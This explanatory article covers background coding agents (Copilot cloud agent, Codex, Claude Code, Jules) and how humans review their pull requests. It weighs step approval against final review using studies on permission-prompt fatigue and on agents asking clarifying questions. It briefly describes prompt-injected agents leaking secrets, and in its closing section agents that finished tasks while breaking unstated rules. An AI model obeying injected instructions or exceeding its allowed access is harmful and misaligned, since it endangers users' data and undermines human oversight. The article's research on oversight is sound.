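# Background coding agents and human review at the pull request

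## How coding agents moved from the editor to the background

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model that can carry out a programming task from start to finish. It reads a software project's files, edits them, runs commands, and uses the results to decide what to do next. The first widely used agents worked in the user's editor or terminal, where the user could watch them. During 2025, OpenAI, GitHub, Google, Cursor and Anthropic all released agents that work on a machine in the cloud while the user does other things. These agents usually return a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes that others can inspect before it joins the shared code.

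The move to the background changes where in the process a person checks an agent's work. In the editor, a programmer can see each edit as it happens and stop a bad one, but a programmer using a background agent may see nothing until the work is finished. Most of the checking then falls to code review, which software teams developed for code written by people. Developers, toolmakers and researchers disagree about whether code review is adequate for agents' work, and about where else in the process people should check it.

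### How a change reaches the shared code

Most software teams keep their code in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. A programmer records a set of related edits as a commit, with a short description, and the team can undo it later. To avoid disrupting colleagues, programmers usually make commits on a branch, a line of development separate from the main version. On GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts a large share of the world's repositories, work often begins with an issue, which is a post describing a bug or a wanted feature. The team can assign an issue to one of its members.

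Once the branch is ready, the programmer opens a pull request. Colleagues see a diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes. They can comment on particular lines, ask for revisions or approve. Someone then merges the pull request, which adds the change to the shared code. Many teams block merging until one or more people have approved. A draft pull request is marked to show that the author is still working on it.

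Automated tests do part of the checking before a colleague looks at the code. A test is a small piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. For a web shop, a test might enter a postcode with a space in the middle and confirm that the checkout page accepts it. Teams commonly run all their tests whenever someone pushes (uploads) new commits. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions, and each automated job on it is called a workflow. Some workflows also build the program and release it to users. These may hold passwords and access keys, so running code in them that nobody has read is risky. Tests will miss any fault that nobody wrote a test for.

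Human code review has three purposes. The most obvious is to find defects, including kinds that tests rarely catch, such as code that works but solves the wrong problem. Review also spreads knowledge, because a reviewer who has read a change knows how that part of the program works and can repair it when the author is away. The third purpose is shared ownership, since the author is no longer the only one answerable for a change after a second person has approved it. When a model wrote the code, spreading knowledge and sharing ownership matter at least as much as finding defects, because the reviewer may be the only person who has read it, though arguments about agents tend to focus on defects.

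### Autocomplete, interactive agents and background agents

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts AI coding tools into autocomplete, "sync" agents and "async" agents, and the programmer has a different job with each.

Autocomplete reached a wide public first, when GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022. As the programmer types, the tool proposes the next few words or lines, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. The programmer checks the tool's output every few seconds, a few lines at a time, and still does everything after that, including the commit and the pull request.

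Sync agents, or interactive agents, date from early 2025. The programmer describes a task in a sentence or a paragraph, and the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The programmer watches, answers questions and, in more cautious settings, gives step approval, which is permission for a single action before the agent takes it. By default, GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, asks before it modifies a file or runs a command that may be dangerous, according to GitHub's *Application card*. When the agent finishes, the programmer decides whether to commit the result.

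With an async or background agent, a person writes the task and hands it over, and the agent plans, edits, tests and commits without asking. The person can usually watch a live log, but they focus mainly on wording the task and on the final review, when they inspect the finished pull request before anyone merges it.

### One background run, from issue to merge

GitHub's Copilot coding agent (now called Copilot cloud agent) is a convenient example because its work and the human review happen on the same site. Suppose a web shop's checkout page rejects postcodes containing a space, and someone on the team has written an issue about it.

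A team member assigns the issue to Copilot, as they might to a colleague. According to GitHub's launch announcement, the agent acknowledges the issue with an eyes emoji, then starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, on GitHub Actions. It copies the repository onto that machine, installs what the project needs, and searches for code relevant to the issue. The machine is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, and GitHub destroys it when the session ends.

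Next the agent edits the code. In the postcode case, it might find the function that validates addresses, loosen the pattern and add a test for a postcode with a space. It can run the project's tests and linters (programs that flag likely mistakes and style problems) on its own machine, and revise the code when something fails. In the launch version, the agent pushed commits to a draft pull request as it worked and kept the description up to date. Anyone on the team could follow its reasoning in a session log, which recorded what the agent read, ran and changed.

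When the agent finishes, it tags the person who assigned the task and requests a review. The reviewer reads the description and the diff, and might notice that the new pattern also accepts an empty postcode. If the reviewer leaves a comment about this, the agent takes it as a new instruction and pushes another commit. This continues until someone approves and merges the pull request or gives up on it. The agent does not merge its own work, as Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains, so a person makes the final decision.

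GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists the limits for each task as one repository, one branch and one pull request, with a hard stop at 59 minutes. At launch, GitHub recommended the agent for tasks of low to medium complexity in well-tested codebases. The testing condition is probably the more important one, because in a project with few tests, neither the agent nor the reviewer can easily find out whether the postcode fix has broken something else.

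### What became of the launch safeguards

GitHub launched the agent with default restrictions. The agent could push only to branches it had created, so it could not change the main branch. It could reach only a short list of trusted internet addresses. The person who had asked the agent for a pull request could not approve it, so any approval the repository required had to come from someone else. Workflows could not run on the agent's code until a person allowed them.

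Most of these are still defaults in late 2026, but administrators can now loosen several of them, and GitHub has added new checks.

The draft pull request has changed most visibly. On 31 March 2026, GitHub announced in *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* that the agent could work on a branch without opening a pull request. The user reads the diff, asks for revisions and opens a pull request when satisfied. The user can also ask for a written plan and approve it before the agent writes any code. GitHub has since made this the default for sessions that start on its own site, where the agent opens a pull request only if the user asks for one. Tasks from issues or connected tools such as Slack and Jira still lead straight to a pull request, with neither check beforehand.

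By default, GitHub still requires a person to approve Actions workflows for Copilot's coding agent before they run. It treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, whose code might misuse the credentials available to a workflow. But waiting for approval delays test results, so GitHub let repository administrators drop the requirement, as announced on 13 March in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). On the settings page, GitHub warns that doing so may give unreviewed code write access to the repository or access to its secrets.

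In July 2025, GitHub also gave repository owners simpler controls over which internet addresses Copilot's coding agent can reach, and the option of switching the firewall off (*Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent*, 2025). If the firewall blocks a request, the agent adds a warning to the pull request. Since April 2026, organisations have been able to set the firewall for all their repositories at once and stop individual administrators from adding exceptions (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). The firewall is still on by default.

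The session log has become easier to use because each of the agent's commits now links to it. A reviewer puzzled by a line can trace it to the session that produced it, even months later. Each commit also carries a signature confirming that it came from the agent unaltered, and lists as co-author the person who started the task.

At launch, GitHub's Copilot agent responded to review comments automatically, which was awkward for reviewers who only wanted to talk to each other. After complaints, GitHub changed the agent to respond only when someone with write access mentioned it by name, as *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explained that August.

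Many of the checks GitHub has added are automatic. By default, the agent scans its new code for security holes, passwords left in the text and outside packages with known vulnerabilities. Copilot code review, GitHub's automated reviewer (an AI system that comments on or approves pull requests), also checks the code. The agent tries to fix any problems found before it completes the pull request. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex can also run inside GitHub, which extended the security scans to them in June (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

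The rule about approval has changed the most in principle. The person who requested the work still cannot approve it, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. But in September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview feature that lets the automated reviewer submit an approval that counts toward the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and new commits cancel the approval just as they cancel a human one. When an administrator turns it on, a required approval no longer guarantees that a second person has read the code. The new setting is somewhat at odds with GitHub's advice in the *Application card* to use Copilot code review as a supplement to human review and never as a replacement.

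### The launches of 2025

The idea predated the rush of products. Devin, an autonomous programming agent from the start-up Cognition, was submitting pull requests under its own account by the end of 2024. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), a study of agents' pull requests on GitHub, counts Devin's from 24 December 2024. Google previewed its own agent, Jules, that month.

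Then four companies introduced background coding agents within eleven days. The first was the company behind Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Cursor's *Simplified Pricing, Background Agent and Refreshed Inline Edit* (2025), the release notes for 10 May, announced an early preview for some users of agents that run in their own remote environments. Cursor's staff had found them useful for small fixes, investigations and first drafts of medium-sized pull requests. A few weeks later the company opened the feature to everyone in version 1.0, described in Cursor's *Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*. The same release added Bugbot, which automatically reviews pull requests.

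OpenAI followed on 16 May. Its *Introducing Codex* (2025) presented a cloud agent that usually took one to 30 minutes per task and could work on many tasks at once, each in a separate sandbox. The agent had no internet access at first; OpenAI made it optional on 3 June. The agent supported its account of what it had done with excerpts from terminal logs and test results, but OpenAI told users that it was still essential to review all the code by hand before using it.

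GitHub announced the Copilot coding agent on 19 May. That day, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) remarked in *Jules* that everyone seemed to be releasing assistants that submit pull requests. He had just tried Google's agent, Jules, from his phone by pasting in an issue with no further instructions. Jules returned a pull request with failing tests, and he found it hard to judge the agent's work on a small screen. Google officially announced Jules's public beta on 20 May and opened it to users worldwide (Korevec, 2025, *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*). Jules left beta on 6 August (Willison, 2025).

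Anthropic followed on 20 October with *Claude Code on the web* (2025), a research preview that moved an agent people already used in their terminals onto the company's cloud machines. Anthropic has since renamed the feature "cloud sessions", which it declared generally available on 23 September 2026.

These products differed in when and how users could intervene. Users could not correct the first version of Codex in the middle of a task, which OpenAI listed as a limitation. Jules showed its plan before changing anything, and users could alter the plan before, during or after the work. Cursor let users send follow-up messages or take over the task, and Anthropic let them steer a session while it ran. The companies made these choices before there was much evidence about which point was best for human review.

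### How many pull requests come from agents

Li and colleagues, who made the first large count, found that Codex had produced 411,621 pull requests in public GitHub repositories by 22 June 2025, a little over five weeks after its launch. That was about 90% of the pull requests they found from five agents, and some 17 times as many as Devin, the runner-up, had produced. Only 7,122 of the 456,535 pull requests were in repositories with at least 500 stars (user bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity), and among those Devin was slightly ahead of Codex. Nearly all the early pull requests went to small or little-known projects, which may have had no second person to review them. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a later edition of the dataset, with 932,791 pull requests from 72,189 developers.

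More recent figures come from Willison, who searched GitHub in early October 2025, and from Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a website that tracks agents' public activity week by week.

| Agent | Total to 22 June 2025 (Li and colleagues) | Total to early October 2025 (Willison) | New in the week to 25 October 2026 (Amplifying) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (cloud) | 411,621 | 1,900,000 | 334,000 |
| Devin | 24,893 | – | 8,709 |
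| GitHub Copilot | 16,531 | 247,000 | 12,966 |
| Cursor | 1,981 | – | 128,000 |
| Claude Code | 1,509 | 146,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Jules | – | 35,400 | 27,021 |

If the figures are taken at face value, Codex's cloud service now opens about three times as many pull requests a week as it averaged in its first months. Claude Code has overtaken it by a wide margin, and on 31 October 2026 Claude's mark appeared on 19.8% of public pull requests.

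Neither figure is a clean measure of background work. The Claude Code counts rely on a line of text that the tool can leave in commits or pull requests whether or not the programmer was watching it work, so they mix interactive and background use in unknown proportions. The Codex row is closer to a measure of background work because it is meant to count only the cloud service, but the number is doubtful. Amplifying's product page for the tool, *OpenAI Codex*, estimates 293,000 pull requests for the week to 8 November 2026, but also reports that a sample of 3,652 recent public pull requests contained none from Codex. If Claude's 1.6 million a week make up about a fifth of the public total, a sample of that size should have included more than a hundred from Codex, so one of the two methods must be inaccurate.

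Other errors make the count too low. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* found 88,943 pull requests from Copilot's account over 30 days around April 2026, and cautioned that counting bot accounts misses AI-written code that people submit under their own names. Public searches also miss private repositories, where most companies keep their code. Copilot's lower weekly figure in October may partly reflect GitHub's decision to stop opening a pull request for every session, though the two trackers may also count differently. It seems safe to say that agents now open hundreds of thousands of public pull requests a week, but it is much less certain how many of those come from unattended runs.

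### One product, two degrees of supervision

The makers have also blurred the categories. Demirer and colleagues point out that Codex and Claude Code can each work in either mode. A developer can work through small pieces of a job with the agent, or assign a larger one and wait for the pull request. In its launch post, OpenAI said it expected real-time pairing and delegation to converge. In Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, a programmer can start a conversation with an agent and then pass the task to Copilot in the cloud from the same chat window, as Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* shows.

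Where an agent runs doesn't determine whether anyone supervises it. A programmer can give Copilot CLI blanket permission to edit files and run commands, and it will work through a task on an ordinary laptop without further approval. A programmer can also watch an entire cloud session and correct the agent as it works. GitHub lets teams set its cloud agent to start on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue, so a run may begin without anyone knowing.

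Interactive and background use differ in how often a person checks the agent's work and whether the agent has to wait for each check. The same developer may do both in one morning with the same tool, approving each edit to the payment code while letting the agent fix the postcode bug on its own.

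## The case for one check at the end of the task

Someone who approves an agent's every edit and command has to stay nearby, and the agent has to wait for each answer. Supporters of final review would let the agent finish before a person checks the result. They say this frees people for other work, that software teams already know how to inspect a stranger's pull request, and that a sandbox limits the damage from mistakes while the agent works. They also doubt that much is lost by giving up step approval because, they say, many people were approving steps without reading them, though the evidence for this comes almost entirely from interactive agents.

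### Several tasks and one reader

When GitHub launched its coding agent, it presented it as a way to hand off boring, time-consuming tasks. It quoted James Zabinski of the consulting firm EY, who looked forward to each developer having an "agent-driven team, all working in parallel".

Background agents are hard to combine with step approval. Three agents that each ask for permission every minute would leave their user little time for anything else, and an agent that needs approval while its user is at lunch stops working. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about interactive agents. One complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

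Willison, the programmer who tried Jules from his phone, was sceptical about running several agents because he already struggled to review the output of one. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) says he changed his mind because many useful tasks need very little review, although he can still review and merge only one significant change at a time. An agent can explain how part of a program works, build a throwaway prototype to find out whether two libraries are compatible, or clear up a warning that the tests keep printing. He also delegates larger jobs if he has already chosen the approach and written a detailed specification, because he then knows what the code ought to do.

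In June 2025, Willison gave Codex's cloud service a typical small job. Links to his blog showed raw formatting symbols in their social media previews. He described the fault, asked for passing tests and left the agent alone. After four minutes and 12 seconds, it returned a change that edited two page templates and added one test. He could confirm the fix by looking at a preview.

The argument from parallel work is strongest for tasks like this, which take much less time to check than to do. It is weaker when three large changes finish on the same afternoon and all need the same reviewer.

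### Disposable branches and limited access

Open-source maintainers regularly receive pull requests from people they have never met. Supporters of final review argue that agents don't need a new procedure, because pull request review already assumes that the author may be wrong or even malicious. When GitHub launched its agent, it similarly assured customers that their existing branch protections would apply to the agent as they did to everyone else.

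A team can also delete a bad branch and lose only the time and money the agent spent on it. Willison sometimes gives an agent a difficult task with no intention of keeping the code, to see which files it changes and where it gets stuck. Another programmer, Josh Bleecher Snyder, calls this sending out a scout. Many ordinary runs go unmerged too. In Willison's October 2025 count, teams had merged 61.5% of Copilot's public pull requests, although some of the rest were still open.

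Deleting the branch doesn't undo harm the agent did elsewhere while it worked, so the case for a single check at the end also depends on the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a sandbox must limit both which files the agent can read or change and which internet addresses it can reach. Without the network limit, an agent that has read malicious instructions could send out any secrets within its reach, and without the file limit, it could tamper with files outside its workspace and use them to get onto the network. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic also keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox, and a separate program checks that the agent pushes only to its assigned branch.

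Willison relies on this separation. He runs agents without approvals on his own laptop only when he is confident that no malicious instructions can reach them. He sends riskier tasks to the cloud, where he thinks the worst likely outcome is a leak of his source code. Most of that code is already public, so a leak would matter less to him than to a bank.

The protection also depends on the settings. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval systems, notes that a sandbox can replace approvals only if someone has configured it correctly. Willison had given Codex internet access for those riskier tasks. When OpenAI first offered that option, its documentation told users to allow only the addresses they needed and to review the agent's work log as well as its output, which means reading more than the diff.

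### How carefully people read permission prompts

Anthropic has published most of the numbers on step approval, all from interactive use of Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

An approval rate that high suggests that people aren't studying the requests, but it is weak evidence on its own. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so someone who studied every request might approve just as many.

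The settings people choose are stronger evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with permission prompts switched off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. These users had decided not to review at least some kinds of steps. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

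Anthropic also ran an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the check had allowed. About one command in ten got past both.

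The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because the project was not theirs and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic was also comparing people with a feature it wanted customers to adopt. Even so, if step approval caught three times as many dangerous commands in real projects as the 13.6% caught in the test, it would still miss most of them.

An independent experiment had a better result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of tasks such as email and purchases. Participants who approved each action separately answered 18 prompts and stopped about 60% of the seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. Several differences could explain the gap. Overreach made up more than a third of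 Yan's prompts, whereas Anthropic planted one bad command in a long run of ordinary ones. Yan's participants had also practised judging examples beforehand, and a request to spend money is easier to understand than a line of shell code. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can catch a bad step when prompts are few and clear, but coding agents seldom present them that way.

Practitioners vary in how carefully they say they read permission requests. Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. People tend to overstate their diligence in such surveys. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they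 read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

### Why people stop reading

The usual explanation is habituation. Someone sees dozens of similar prompts, approves them all and suffers no harm. Because careful reading takes longer and almost never turns up a problem, the person eventually responds to the familiar look of the prompt without taking in the words. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. A third of the survey respondents said they had grown less careful over time.

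Anthropic's experiment gives the most direct support. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands planted early in a session, but only about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic did not report how it chose when each command appeared. The decline fits habituation but does not establish it as the cause, because tiredness or a wish to finish would have the same effect.

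Habituation within a session also doesn't explain most of the failure, because even the early testers missed 83% of the commands. They may have brought the habit with them from years of dismissing pop-up boxes, and they may also have found the prompts hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever code is inside. In 80 of the paper's 290 reports of agents damaging files, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. These counts don't show how often either leads to harm, because the collection leaves out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

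Fewer prompts would help if people stop reading them because there are too many, but may not help if people cannot tell what a command will do.

Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Users often reject a plan because they want something else, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does suggest that they engage when asked about the work as a whole. That is encouraging for final review, which also covers the whole, but it is at least as good an argument for checking a plan before the agent starts.

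### How Anthropic cut down on prompts

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each request as requests pile up, appeared within weeks of Claude Code's release. The company's first remedy was an optional sandbox on the user's own machine. Inside it the agent could work mostly without asking, and the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic announced the sandbox in October 2025 together with the cloud version of Claude Code, and justified both by saying that a firm boundary lets the agent work with less supervision.

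The sandbox didn't suit everyone. Each new capability needed configuring, and tasks that required wider network access didn't work inside it. Many users turned the prompts off, and Anthropic built auto mode mainly for them. A second AI model examines the riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. Edits to files inside the project skip this check, because version control lets the user inspect and undo them later. As in the argument from disposable branches, the agent can make reversible changes freely and the user can look at them afterwards.

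In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. Its engineers had earlier tested auto mode on 52 real actions that had gone too far, and it let 17% through. They wrote that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and advised against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anthropic's evidence therefore counts heavily against step approval as most people practise it, but much less against step approval done well.

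### Interrupting instead of approving

The same habits may instead mean that experienced users still supervise, but in a different way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares interactive Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

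Anthropic took this to mean that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. On this view, the growing use of automatic approval is not a sign of carelessness, and a background run takes away the kind of supervision that skilled users have come to prefer.

The rise in interruptions has other possible causes, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may take on harder tasks. Someone who approves every step can redirect the agent by refusing a request, and so has less need to interrupt. Part of the increase may therefore reflect a different way of correcting the agent rather than more correction. And 9% is not very high. A heading in The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed how little more often experienced users intervene. But the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, so many turns give users no reason to interrupt.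 The study counted interruptions and can't show whether they came at the right moments.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 52.3% of practitioners said they checked the result at the end, and 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. The two groups overlap, so many respondents evidently see final review as an addition to watching the agent.

During a background run, the user is unlikely to interrupt at the right time, even if the product allows it, because they are doing something else. This matters most when the agent lacks information. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, and the most common, at 32%, was that the user needed to supply missing technical context or a correction. In a background run, the user may only give that correction in a review comment, after the agent has built everything else on the mistake. The next most common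 cause, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A time limit can handle some of those cases without anyone watching.

Anthropic has since become more doubtful about watching as a safeguard. It points out in its post on containment that the user has to be technical and attentive enough to notice an agent going off course, which is less realistic with several agents at once. If so, people who want to run five agents can't count on either careful approvals or good interruptions, and most of the protection has to come from the check at the end.

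### What companies say they gain

Companies that run agents unattended report more output, though nearly all the published accounts come from firms selling the agents. Adobe's team for pricing and promotional pages in more than 90 countries built a process in which Claude Code makes and checks the pages, then gives engineers finished pull requests to review. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, has agents work overnight to improve its evaluation scores, with pull requests ready by morning. Both examples appear in Anthropic's announcement of the new default. In GitHub's launch post, Alex Devkar of the car retailer Carvana says the agent turns specifications into production code in minutes.

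Anthropic also reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests than those who don't. Enthusiastic or productive programmers may be the most likely to turn it on, so auto mode may not have caused the difference. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. The customer and internal figures both mix supervised and unsupervised sessions.

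The accounts make it plausible that people who stop approving each step get more done, at least when the results are easy to test, as with web pages and evaluation scores. None of these companies reported how long its engineers spend reviewing the extra pull requests, how many they reject, or how many faults they find afterwards. A team would need those numbers to know whether it had gained anything overall.

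### The last check has to be a real one

Final review leaves nearly all of the human judgement to the pull request, so the case for it fails if the reviewer only glances at the code. A reviewer who knows what the change is meant to do is much more likely to review it well. Willison finds it hard to review unexpected code because he first has to work out its purpose and whether the project needs it. If he wrote the specification himself, he has already answered those questions. Teams may lose some of this advantage under GitHub's rule against approving a pull request one has requested, because the deciding review then comes from a colleague who may be seeing the idea for the first time.

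The pressures that weaken step approval also affect review at the end of the task. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that when he has three hours left before a deadline, he has the agent generate the code, tests that it works and ships it without reading any of it. Larger numbers of pull requests could make this more common.

Reviewers of agents' pull requests seem to relax with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests in public GitHub projects, 11,429 reviews in all. Most of the pull requests came from Copilot and Devin, so this evidence is closer to background use than the data on permission prompts. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left fewer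 comments on particular lines, down from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation. They found that the size of the pull requests hardly changed, and that approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell over the same months. But they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. If the code was getting better, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. The drop in comments is also weaker evidence than it looks, since reviewers usually have fewer complaints about changes they approve. The results fit improving code about as well as they fit declining attention, so the evidence against final review is weaker than the evidence against step approval, where Anthropic's testers approved plainly dangerous commands.

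Some users avoid the problem by deliberately leaving certain work unchecked and keeping it away from anything important. In *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex*, Willison (2025) describes assigning two or three research tasks a day, each of which produces a pull request with a written report. He admits that he doesn't review the reports in much detail. He calls them slop, his word for AI output published without human review, and keeps them in a separate repository.

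## The case for staying with the agent while it works

Final review works best when the agent starts with all the information it needs, but often it doesn't. Whoever wrote the web shop's postcode issue asked for the checkout page to accept a space, but didn't say whether the shop should keep the space when it saves the address. Suppose the delivery company's system rejects postcodes with spaces. When the agent reaches the code that saves addresses, a programmer watching it can tell it in one sentence to remove the space. Someone who sees only the finished pull request may find that the agent guessed wrong, wrote tests for the wrong format and changed three other files to match.

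Supporters of close supervision argue that a wrong assumption is easiest to fix when the agent makes it, and that small changes are easier to judge than large ones. They also expect a person who follows the work to understand the code better afterwards. Someone has to be present and paying attention, but they don't have to approve every command, which most people do badly.

### Karpathy's short leash

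The best-known advocate is Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla. In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he advised programmers to keep AI on a short leash. According to Circleback's notes on the talk, *Andrej Karpathy Keynote at YC AI Startup School*, he recommended working in small steps, giving the AI one concrete task at a time, and wording it specifically so that the result is more likely to pass a check. Karpathy had coined the term "vibe coding" for the opposite habit of accepting every change unread. But in a March 2025 post that Willison reproduced, he said he rarely did this, and more often still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked.

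Karpathy seems to have changed his view since, though not completely. In June 2026, Willison quoted him as saying of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that working software increasingly comes "out on a tap", and that people can ask for single-use apps or giant research projects. Few people would watch an agent build those step by step. But in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes him as saying that agents' code sometimes gives him "a little bit of a heart attack" because it works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. The two remarks are compatible if he is happy to delegate throwaway software but is more careful with code that someone will have to maintain.

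Developers who work with an agent in the editor don't necessarily control it closely. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a study in which Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers use Cursor. Some tried to hand over the whole task at once, while others split it up and had the agent solve one part at a time.

People also tend to work out what they want as they go. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) analysed 11,579 editor sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot and found that developers rarely specified a task fully at the start, instead refining their requests during the session. This suggests that many first requests would make poor instructions for a background agent. However, people may write short requests because they expect to follow up, and they might write fuller ones before leaving the agent to work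 alone.

### What agents do when a detail is missing

When a task description is incomplete, an agent can look for the missing details in the code, ask someone or guess. To see which it does, researchers take coding tasks with known solutions, remove details from the descriptions and give the agent a way to ask for them. A second language model, which has the full description, usually plays the user. The agent works alone, as it would in a background run, but can ask the simulated user questions at any time.

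*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, on vague versions of 500 real GitHub issues. The models almost never asked questions without explicit encouragement. When they were required to ask, they solved up to 74% more issues than they did from the vague descriptions alone. Claude Sonnet 4 made the best use of the answers, solving 89% as many issues as it did with the full descriptions.

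Getting the models to ask at the right time was harder. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the vague issues, even when told that it could ask if anything was unclear. When the researchers told it that questions were critical to success, that share fell to 18%, and it asked needlessly about only 3% of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder, a strong model at the time, never asked under any of the instructions. The benefit in real use may be smaller, because the simulated user was always willing to answer and could reveal which files needed changing.

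In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the choice. Their coding test used 100 vague versions of 75 tasks, and a model succeeded if at least one of its three attempts passed.

| Model | Success with full task | Vague task, no way to ask | Vague task, free to ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
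| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Of the four models, GPT-5.2 was the only one that asked questions often and the only one that gained much. But all four solved most of the vague tasks without any answers. In 35 of the 100 versions, agents could reliably infer the missing detail, so a question would have wasted the user's time.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 150 coding tasks, each with several gaps, usually three to five, that an agent could neither guess nor resolve from the code. Four models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 67–85% of the tasks when given full information, but only 1–9% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. In the latter case, they asked about only 24–36% of the gaps.

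That sharp drop is partly due to the test's design, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an even chance of noticing each of four gaps, it will find all four only about 6% of the time. In everyday tasks, an agent can miss more and still succeed, but the models asked about only a small share of the gaps, which is still a bad sign for anyone who expects a background agent to stop and check.

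The newest results come from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in four harnesses (the software that runs a model and gives it tools). The 48 tasks covered general computer work, from setting directory permissions to transcribing audio. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the test is a fair imitation of an unattended run.

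With full instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Success fell to 25.0% when the researchers made the goal ambiguous and to 12.5% when they removed it. In some of those runs, the agent stopped to ask a question that nobody answered. Huang and colleagues estimated that answers would have raised the success rate with the goal removed from 12.5% to about 37%.

When the researchers left out a rule about what the agent was allowed to do, it finished the task 77.5% of the time, slightly more often than with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. For a reviewer, this kind of failure is worse than an unfinished task because the work looks complete. If the agent read a file it should have left alone, the diff may not show it, and the reviewer would have to find it in the session log. Someone watching could have stopped the agent when it opened the file.

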